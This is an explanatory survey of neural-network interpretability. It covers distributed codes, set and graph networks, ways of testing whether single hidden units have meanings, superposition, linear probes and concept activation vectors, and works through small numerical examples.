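# Interpreting neural networks with distributed hidden representations: images, sets and graphs

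## Hidden units, distributed codes and three kinds of input

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a molecule, into an output, such as a label or a score, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by come from training rather than from a programmer, so anyone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer has to work that out afterwards. Interpretability is the field that studies how to do this. Much of the difficulty comes from the hidden units, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Nobody assigns them meanings, and most networks spread each piece of information over many of them.

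### A network small enough to work by hand

A unit holds one number, its activity. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes the usual way to compute it. The unit multiplies the activity of each incoming unit by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Hinton used the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks every connection runs from a lower layer to a higher one. A hidden unit is one that belongs to neither the input nor the output.

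Hinton also mentions a very simple task that defeats two inputs wired straight to one output unit. Each input is 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to solve it:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

For the input (1, 0), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 0. For (1, 1), both hidden units are 0, so the output equals the output unit's bias, which is 1. Without the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ would always cancel, and the output would be 1 for every input.

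Both hidden units are easy to name. The unit h₁ is active when only the first input is on, and h₂ when only the second is. But a different pair does the job equally well:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂

Now h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ is active only when both are on. The two networks give identical outputs on all four possible inputs, so you can't tell from the outputs which pair of hidden units a network has.

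Training usually leaves this choice open too, because the examples specify only the desired outputs, not what the hidden units should do. Training starts from small random weights. It then repeatedly measures the error between the actual and desired outputs, uses backpropagation to compute how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

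### Local and distributed codes

The simplest scheme for hidden units is a local code, with one unit for each concept. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted this with a distributed code, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each concept and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts.

The classic demonstration comes from Hinton (1986). *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same shape and 12 people in each. The 12 relationships in the trees give 104 facts, each posed as a question such as "Colin has-aunt whom?" The input is a local code, with one unit per person and one per relationship, so every pair of people starts out equally similar. The 24 person units feed a bottleneck of 6 hidden units, and the 12 relationship units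 feed another 6. Both groups feed a layer of 12, then one of 6, and finally 24 output units, one for each possible answer. If Colin has two aunts, two output units should be active.

The bottleneck has only 6 units for 24 people, so it cannot give each person a separate unit. After the network had made 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton examined the weights into those 6 units. Unit 1 mainly separated English from Italian people. Unit 2 tracked generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 tracked the branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the input. No unit represented sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer ("aunt" can only be a woman). Such features let the network use simple general rules, such as that the father of an Italian is Italian. Of the four facts held back from training, the network got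 all four right in one run and three in another, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

Hinton named a role for only three of the six person units, although the result is sometimes remembered as a network whose hidden units turned out to have meanings. He had also added weight decay, which shrinks every weight by 0.2% after each update, to make the weights easier to interpret. Without it, 573 passes had been enough to bring the error close to zero. Weight decay also sometimes split one job between two units with nearly identical weights of half the size. Large networks trained on photographs are harder to interpret than this small one.

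The example also shows that "distributed" is a relative term. The code is distributed with respect to people, since Colin is a pattern over six units, but close to local with respect to nationality. Hinton later complained that much confusion came from overlooking that "local" and "distributed" both describe the relation between a network and some vocabulary. One can always invent a vocabulary in which the same network has a local code, though a person may not be able to understand the invented terms.

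Distributed codes have practical advantages, which is why training so often produces them. With a local code, six on-off units can represent only six things, but with a distributed code they can represent up to 64, one for each pattern of activity. Hinton and colleagues found a related advantage for continuous quantities such as position. Suppose that each of n units is active whenever a point in a k-dimensional space falls inside that unit's zone of radius r, and that the zones overlap. As the point moves along a line, the pattern changes each time it crosses the border of a zone, so the number of positions one can tell apart grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. This advantage depends on few points being present at once, because when points crowd together, many arrangements produce the same pattern.

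The other advantage of a distributed code is generalisation by similarity. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" has a similar pattern, those changes also affect what the network predicts for gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the association shifts to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from those apes. In a local code, the gorilla unit has separate connections, so the network needs an extra mechanism to transfer the fact. A new concept is also easier to add to a distributed code, because it needs only a new pattern, whereas a local code needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Such a unit is unlikely to exist if connections are random. In a network of a million units, each connected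 to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit is connected to all six units in a given set is about one in a million.

However, a distributed code with more capacity may generalise less well. To represent four shapes in four colours, a local code needs 16 units, a code with one unit per shape and one per colour needs 8, and a dense binary code needs 4. Olah (2023) argued in *Distributed Representations* that the last two codes, though both called distributed, follow competing strategies. The 8-unit code represents shape and colour separately, so whatever the network learns about "red" applies to every red shape, and a person can interpret the code part by part. The 4-unit code uses fewer units but loses that structure, so a weighted sum of its units cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes. Real networks can mix the two strategies when few features occur together, storing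 more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

A distributed code can still be read in principle. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, conceded that distributed codes are far harder to understand than local ones but denied that being distributed makes them unanalyzable. Elman found grammatical structure in the hidden layer of a small language network by looking for the main directions along which the layer's activity varied, instead of inspecting units one at a time.

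### Images, sets and graphs

How to explain a prediction also depends on the form of the input. An image is a fixed grid. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 numbers in which the first is always the top left corner. Each pixel position has the same neighbours in every image, so it makes sense to ask what a given position contributed to the prediction.

A set has no fixed places for its elements. The usual example is a point cloud, the collection of three-dimensional points that a laser scanner records from the surface of an object. The order of the points means nothing, and their number varies from one scan to the next. Xie and Tong (2025), in *Advances in Set Function Learning*, explain that if one lists the points and feeds them to an ordinary image network, shuffling the list can change the predicted class, although the object is the same.

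A set model should therefore be invariant to order. For every reordering π of the M elements,

f(x₁, …, x_M) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(M)).

If the model gives one output per element, the matching requirement is equivariance, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Xie and Tong list several ways to achieve invariance. One can sort the elements first, train on many shuffled copies (which achieves invariance only approximately), or build invariance into the network by merging the elements with an operation that ignores order.

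Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, took the last route, with a model of the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), summed over all x in X.

One network, φ, maps each element of the set to a vector separately. The model adds these vectors, a step called pooling, and a second network, ρ, computes the output from the sum. For example, suppose the model must compute the variance of the set {0, 3, 6}. If φ(x) = (1, x, x²), the three vectors are (1, 0, 0), (1, 3, 9) and (1, 6, 36). They add up to (3, 9, 45), which gives the number of elements, their sum and the sum of their squares. From these, ρ can compute the variance as 45/3 − (9/3)² = 6, and the result is the same whatever the order of the elements.

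Zaheer and colleagues proved that when the possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every order-invariant function has this form. For example, φ can turn element number n into a decimal with a single 1 in the nth place. The sum then shows exactly which elements are present, and ρ can map it to any output. For elements drawn from a continuum, such as real numbers, they proved this only for sets of a fixed size. The theorem guarantees that suitable φ and ρ exist, but it gives no reason to expect the pooled units to be as easy to interpret as a count and a total.

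In one experiment, Zaheer and colleagues trained models of this form to add up at most 10 digits and tested them on as many as 100. The models generalized much better than networks that read the digits as a sequence. Another set model, PointNet, merges elements by taking the maximum in each dimension instead of the sum (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024, *On permutation-invariant neural networks*). The Set Transformer also compares elements in pairs before it merges them.

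A graph adds edges. In a molecule the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges, and both differ from one molecule to the next. A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a vector for each node and updates it layer by layer from the vectors of its neighbours, a process called message passing. *How Much Does Message Passing Matter?* (2026) writes one layer as

h_v^(k+1) = Combine( h_v^k, Agg( h_u^k : u ∈ N(v) ) ),

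where h_v^k is the vector of node v after k layers and N(v) is the set of its neighbours. So each node first aggregates what its neighbours hold and then combines the result with its own vector. The aggregation has to ignore order, for the same reason as in a set. Common GNN designs such as GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN all fit this formula, according to *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs* (2025), and differ in the functions they put into it.

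In this example, three nodes in a row, A–B–C, each hold a single number. Agg is the sum, and Combine is ReLU(own + aggregate − 3).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After one layer | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| After two layers | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In the first layer, B's own value is 2 and its neighbours' values are 1 and 4, so its new value is 2 + (1 + 4) − 3 = 4. To predict something about the whole graph, the model pools the nodes as a set model would. Summing their values after two layers gives 9. If the edge between B and C is deleted and the starting values stay the same, every node holds 0 after two layers and the sum is also 0. The output therefore depends on the edges as well as the node values.

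The table also shows that after two layers A's value depends on C, through B, even though A has no edge to C. In general, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a network with L layers can draw on nodes at most L steps away. Aggregating by sum distinguishes one neighbour with value 2 from two neighbours with value 2 each, but aggregating by mean or maximum does not.

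### Two questions about a trained model

*Feature Visualization* (2017) identified two main threads of interpretability research. The first is working out what a hidden quantity in a trained model stands for. The paper's own method does this by generating images that strongly activate a chosen unit. The second is attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for instance, passes the output score backwards through the layers to the pixels.

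Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show that an attribution map can locate the features a model uses without identifying them. When a model estimated age from three photographs of faces, the maps highlighted the eye region in all of them. Further analysis, which linked hidden units to example images, suggested that the model had relied on large irides for the young child, more visible white of the eye for the adult, and heavy wrinkles for the person over 60. Achtibat and colleagues also found that the inputs that activate a unit most are not always those in which the model uses it, so knowing what a unit responds to is not enough to tell whether the model uses it for a particular input.

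The small examples above show the same gap, even though they are already fully understood. When the two networks that compare x₁ with x₂ receive the input (1, 1), switching off either input changes the output from 1 to 0 in both. An attribution based on switching inputs off therefore gives both networks the same scores, although their hidden units stand for different things. In the variance model, every pooled quantity has a plain name, but knowing the names doesn't tell us how to divide the output of 6 among the elements 0, 3 and 6. Removing either 0 or 6 alone lowers the variance by 3.75, while removing 3 raises it by 3. These changes add up to a net decrease of 4.5, not 6, and someone still has to decide what a fair division would be.

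## Testing whether a single hidden unit has a meaning

Labeling a hidden unit in an image classifier "cat" is a claim that the unit stands for that concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, split such claims into two parts. The unit should be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the unit should change what the network does with the concept. Most of the usual tests check only the first part, and each can make a unit look more or less meaningful than it is.

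### Looking at the strongest examples

The quickest test is to run many inputs through the network, rank them by the unit's activity and look at the top few. If they have something in common, researchers name the unit after it.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a 2018 language model whose final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated unit 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a bomber in September 1940, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a convincing meaning for the unit, but that meaning would have depended on the collection.

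Many other units behaved in the same way. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were a single unit's top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets but in only 14% of the random ones. Yet the average unit showed 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this to the layout of BERT's hidden space, where each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. They recommended repeating the test on several datasets.

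A short list of top examples can also hide a second meaning. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and image networks contain many such units. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reported a unit whose preferred image blended a yellow dog and a bathtub. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two later cases from ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One unit responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. If the ten strongest images for the lipstick and boar unit all showed lipstick, someone looking only at those images would have no reason to think it also responded to boars.

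The problem remains when researchers generate an image that excites the unit instead of searching for one. Freiesleben objected that the generated image depends heavily on the starting point and the random seed. For one unit, three runs gave images in which people may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

### Scoring the unit over a whole dataset

A more careful test uses the unit's response to every input. For classifiers, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used an index of class selectivity:

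selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity across all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for one class only.

The index can miss polysemantic units. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 classes, and a unit has a mean activity of 10 for lipstick, 10 for wild boars and 0 for everything else. Then μ_rest is 10/999, or about 0.01, and the selectivity is 0.998, so the unit looks like a near-perfect lipstick unit. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that the index can also give a low score to an informative unit, if the unit carries a little information about every class.

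Other definitions of selectivity give other answers. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) called a unit selective only if its activities for one class did not overlap with its activities for the rest. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) compared several measures and found that commonly used ones give values that cluster near the top or bottom of their range. The answer also depends on the choice of concepts. A unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if the concepts are species. Because of this ambiguity, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) avoided any fixed definition of a polysemantic unit.

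Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with a broad vocabulary of concepts instead of the classifier's own classes. They combined several image collections in which people had labelled nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. In a convolutional image network, a unit (or channel) computes an activity at many positions, so it produces a coarse map of each image. The method then works as follows:

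1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region M above the threshold.
3. Compare M with the region L that people labelled with a given concept, adding up areas over the dataset. The score is intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

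The score for a whole layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters agreed on an interpretation for 194 of 256 units. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of those units and a label written by a person for 91%. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the dataset had few suitable words for simple patterns.

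Freiesleben found the IoU threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low, and noted that even the best examples shown reached only about 0.3. These low values partly follow from the method. If a concept fills 5% of the area and the unit marks 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when the unit never fires outside the concept. But the objection is fair for smaller concepts. If M and L have the same area, an IoU of 0.04 means that less than 8% of the marked region lies on the concept. The method also keeps only the best label for each unit, so the unit for lipstick and boars would count as a detector for only one of them. And a unit that tracks something nobody labelled isn't counted as a detector of it.

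### Removing the unit

Ablation tests whether the network uses the unit, which none of these scores measure. Researchers fix the unit's activity, usually at zero, and measure how much worse the network performs.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units selective for particular classes matter more than others by removing units from three networks and measuring the damage. The networks were a small one for handwritten digits (MNIST), a convolutional one for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others. The researchers concluded that studying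 highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for other features.

Their measure of damage was an average over all classes, which can be small even when the damage to one class is large. The first small network in the previous section, which checks whether two inputs agree, is an example. Without h₁ it still gets three of the four input pairs right, but its accuracy on pairs whose inputs differ falls from 100% to 50%.

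Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 classes of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class cut accuracy on that class by over 40% on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

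Freiesleben thought this weak support for named units, since the average loss from removing one was around 8%. Network Dissection had matched up to 37 units in a ResNet to "airplane", and Freiesleben reasoned that removing all of them would probably do little harm. The ten-unit result makes that doubtful, although Zhou and colleagues chose those units by their effect on accuracy, not by their label. A unit's label is also an unreliable guide to its function. Zhou and colleagues used either a unit's selectivity or its overlap with concepts to predict which of the 365 classes would be harmed most by removing it. Either way, they were right about 38% of the time, far more often than chance. Martin likewise found that the class for which a unit is most important is rarely the one for which it is most selective.

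Ablating a unit may change nothing if another unit does the same job, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) pointed out. The result also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activity. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean activity did more damage than fixing them at zero. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. The networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them perform worse. Selectivity does seem to help early in training, according to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023).

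### Comparing the unit with random directions

Even a unit that passes these tests might be no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of units. A mixture corresponds to a direction v in the hidden layer. If φ(x) is the list of the layer's activities for input x, the dot product ⟨φ(x), v⟩ measures how far the input lies along v. A single unit is the case where v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

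Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ranked held-out images by their activation of single units and then along random directions. In both cases the top images resembled one another. Along one random direction in a digit network, for example, the top images were digits with a similar rounded upper stroke. They found the same in AlexNet, and concluded that meaning lies in the layer as a whole, not in its individual units. But they judged the images by eye and gave no scores. The BERT study also suggests that top images would look alike along almost any direction, since its annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, about the same as for single units.

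Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison, using the number of concepts with a detector as a score. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The score fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later found a significant drop in networks trained on both places and objects. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result from ablation. Removing a random direction did less damage to any particular class than removing a unit.

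These results are more compatible with Szegedy and colleagues' findings than they seem. The top few images along any direction may look coherent, even if few directions match a concept across a whole dataset. In image networks, at least, individual units matched concepts more often than arbitrary directions did. The effect of rotating a layer explains why.

### When a layer can be rotated

Suppose a layer has two units, and two features correspond to the directions A = (0.71, 0.71) and B = (0.71, −0.71). Either feature alone gives unit 1 an activity of 0.71, so unit 1 looks polysemantic when examined alone. The layer still keeps the two features separate. Projecting onto A means multiplying each unit's activity by 0.71 and adding the results, which gives 1 for feature A and 0 for feature B. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit. Olah called this a trivial sense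 of "distributed", because rotation leaves the geometry of the features unchanged.

Whether training has any reason to prefer one orientation depends on the neighbouring computations. If two linear steps follow each other, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, any rotation Q between them cancels out:

W₂W₁x = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x.

The network on the right has the same design and the same outputs, but its units are mixtures of the original ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that there is no reason to expect features to correspond to individual units in such a layer.

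An elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it matters how the features line up with the units. If the features lie along the axes, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), ReLU leaves both unchanged. If they are tilted, as A = (0.71, 0.71) and B = (0.71, −0.71), ReLU turns B into (0.71, 0), which has a projection of 0.5 onto each feature. An input that contained only B now looks like an equal mixture of A and B. Most rotations before a ReLU therefore change what the network computes, though reordering the units does not.

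Bau and colleagues used a milder operation in their experiment, rotating the layer's output f(x) after its nonlinearity to get r = Qf(x). The remaining network g can always undo this rotation by computing g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). The rotated representation therefore supports exactly the same predictions with 80% fewer concept detectors, so we can't judge from a network's accuracy whether its units are readable.

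Recent work tests more directly whether the nonlinearity makes the axes special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaced the usual activation functions with ones that favour other directions, and the hidden activities then clustered around those directions instead of the units' axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds the condition that the task must make real use of the nonlinearity. For instance, if a ReLU unit's total input were positive for every example, the unit would behave like a linear one and its axis would mean nothing. The theory concerns two networks whose activities match, up to a linear transformation, at two successive layers. If the task is hard enough to use all the axes of the earlier layer, the networks must match unit by unit there.

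*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that a layer often learns essentially the same features in independent training runs, and that the runs differ mainly in which unit gets which feature. If all rotations were equally good, we would instead expect one run's units to be arbitrary mixtures of another's.

### More features than units

Rotation can't undo superposition, because the layer then holds more features than it has units. Suppose three features share two units, with directions 120 degrees apart:

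v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Reading the layer along v₁ gives 1 when only feature 1 is present, and −0.5 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is. A ReLU changes the −0.5 readings to 0, so a feature that occurs alone is read correctly. But if features 1 and 2 occur together, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each falls to 0.5. If all three occur together, their vectors sum to zero. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

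A single unit's response to each feature depends on the triangle's orientation. In the orientation above, unit 1 looks like a clean detector for feature 1. Rotating the triangle by 60 degrees changes unit 1's activations for the three features to 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so two unrelated features excite it equally. No rotation in two dimensions gives each of the three features its own axis.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use a formula for the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

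D_i = ‖v_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (v_i · v_j)².

For each feature in the triangle, this share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. A feature at right angles to all the others would have a share of 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. A small network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely present, it stored more of them, with some interference. In a related model, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found that many features either get a whole dimension or are ignored, depending on how much each one affects the training error. The number of almost perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the number of units, so the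 potential for packing in features grows quickly with network size.

Newer theory covers how a network can compute with shared units, as well as store features in them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose that the network gives each feature a code, which is a small group of units that all compute the same thing. For example, to detect that x₃ and x₆ are both 1, units 4 and 10 might each compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). If unit 4 also belongs to the code for "x₂ and x₄", together with unit 7, it fires when only x₂ and x₃ are 1, although neither pair is complete. Units 7 and 10 stay silent, so this false alarm can be distinguished from a real detection in the next layer. Unit 4 therefore looks meaningless unless it is read together with the other unit in a code.

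Adler and colleagues found codes of this kind in small networks trained on logical formulas, and could read them from the signs of the weights without running any inputs. As the formulas grew, the codes no longer fit in the networks and accuracy fell sharply. Most of the evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer, so it is unclear how much of a large image classifier works this way.

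Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Unrelated features can be compressed into the same dimensions because they rarely occur together. Other features share dimensions because they are related. The days of the week, for example, may form a circle in a common plane, and treating each day as a separate direction would discard their order.

### Sharing when there is enough room

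Some units become polysemantic even when the network has enough units for each feature to have its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an explanation by Lecomte and colleagues. Because the initial weights are random, two features may both start out closest to the same unit. Training strengthens the connection from each feature to that unit. The two features can keep sharing it if something else in training, such as noise or a penalty on active units, favours sparse activity. If 100 features each started at a random one of 1,000 units, about five pairs would share a unit.

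Units with several meanings could reflect superposition, a rotated layer or an accident of the starting weights, so finding them doesn't show that a network is short of space. According to the same survey, demonstrating superposition requires showing that the feature directions are not at right angles and that the features can still be recovered. Finding more recoverable features than units would be stronger evidence. If features share a unit by accident, widening the layer may not prevent it.

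### When single units can be read

Local codes do occur, and some conditions favour them. Gale and colleagues trained small networks to sort artificial 500-bit patterns into ten classes and usually found that up to 10% of the hidden units were perfectly selective for a class. These units appeared only when members of a class shared enough bits. There were very few when the output layer had one unit per class, as in an ordinary classifier, so the last hidden layer of such a classifier may be a poor place to look for them.

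Bau and colleagues found that deeper image networks had more concept detectors, and that networks trained on places had more than those trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street requires recognising the things in it. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more detectors and left the network's accuracy about the same, but widening the layer further added few new concepts.

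Training methods also affect how many interpretable units a network has. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation makes the axes easier to rotate. The evidence on dropout, which switches off random units during training, is mixed. Gale and colleagues counted 18 selective units per network without dropout and 74 when dropout switched off 90% of the layer, an extreme setting. Zhou and colleagues found that 50% dropout in AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced the number of interpretable units. The two studies used very different tasks and definitions.

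Depth has a mixed effect as well. Later layers have more object detectors, but their units can also be more polysemantic. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found that the median unit in the last block of an image network was more polysemantic than three quarters of the units in the block before. In language models, *Toy Models of Superposition* described units with a single clear meaning as rare, though *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments that found dedicated units for some high-level features in the middle layers.

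A unit is sometimes a good thing to interpret, but a direction may be better. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. They chose 80 units from across ResNet50 and took the 300 images that most strongly activated each one. They then used CRAFT to describe the layer's activity on those images as combinations of ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. (Sparse autoencoders, which are common in work on language models, are also used to find such directions.) In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that did not, then had to say which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

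Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people, of whom 393 passed the attention checks and completed one of three experiments.

| Experiment | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| With a control for object category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| With added synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Participants can sometimes choose the correct image without working out what the unit responds to. If all the weakly exciting images show monkeys, for example, they can simply pick the new image without a monkey. In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore drew the weakly exciting images from similar categories where they could, though they considered this control only partly successful.

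People did better with directions than with single units each time, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But they still did far better than chance with single units, which would be hard to explain if units were meaningless. Colin and colleagues also cautioned that the task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, not whether people understand what the network computes. Setting a direction to zero lowered the network's score for an image more than setting a unit to zero did, except in the earliest block. This suggests that the network relies more on directions, but a direction spans many units, so removing one may take away more of the layer's activity.

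## Finding meaningful directions, and what they look like in graph models

Even if a direction is often easier to interpret than a single unit, a layer has infinitely many directions and most of them mean nothing, so we need a way to find the meaningful ones. Linear probes and concept activation vectors start from labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but someone has to interpret the directions afterwards. All three methods can mislead, and graph models add further difficulties.

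### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small model trained on the activities of a hidden layer while the network itself stays fixed. If z is the list of activities for one input, the probe computes

s = w·z + b.

Researchers train w and b so that s is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The direction of w then serves as the direction for the concept. This requires examples labelled for the concept, some for training the probe and others for testing it. For a yes-or-no concept, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a quantity, they report R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average.

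In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. They caution that a network may never use the information a probe finds in it. For example, the small network that checks whether two inputs agree has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A probe with w = (1, −1) gives 1 for the input (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), so it perfectly identifies which input is on. But the network's output, 1 − h₁ − h₂, depends only on the sum of the hidden units. Moving along (1, −1) raises one unit by as much as it lowers the other, so the output stays the same.

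A probe may also find information that owes little to the network's training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that generates molecules. A small nonlinear probe predicted a molecule's complexity from compressed hidden activities with an R² of 0.75, but a comparison with an untrained network indicated that much of what the probes could predict came from the network's design.

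A probe that fails is hard to interpret too. The network may store the information in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses, or it may not have the information at all. Graph models provide clear examples of missing information. If every node starts with the same value, message passing cannot distinguish one hexagon from two separate triangles, because in both graphs every node has two neighbours identical to itself. *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) tried linear and nonlinear probes on graphs that message passing cannot tell apart. R² for the number of connected components was −0.01, compared with 0.23 on random graphs. When the researchers added information about random walks on each graph, it rose to 0.51.

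### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defined concept activation vectors, which are closely related to probes. To study the concept "striped", for instance, one collects photographs of striped objects and random photographs, records a layer's activities for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

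The method also tests whether a class score responds to the concept. Let f(x) be the layer's activities for image x, and let h_k be the rest of the network, which computes the score for class k. The sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v.

S is positive if a small step along v would raise the class score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of images in the class with a positive S. Researchers test its significance by comparing it with the scores of random vectors, as *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes. In the agreement network above, the gradient of the output is (−1, −1) whenever one input is on, so S is 0 for v = (1, −1), which is correct because the output does not depend on this direction.

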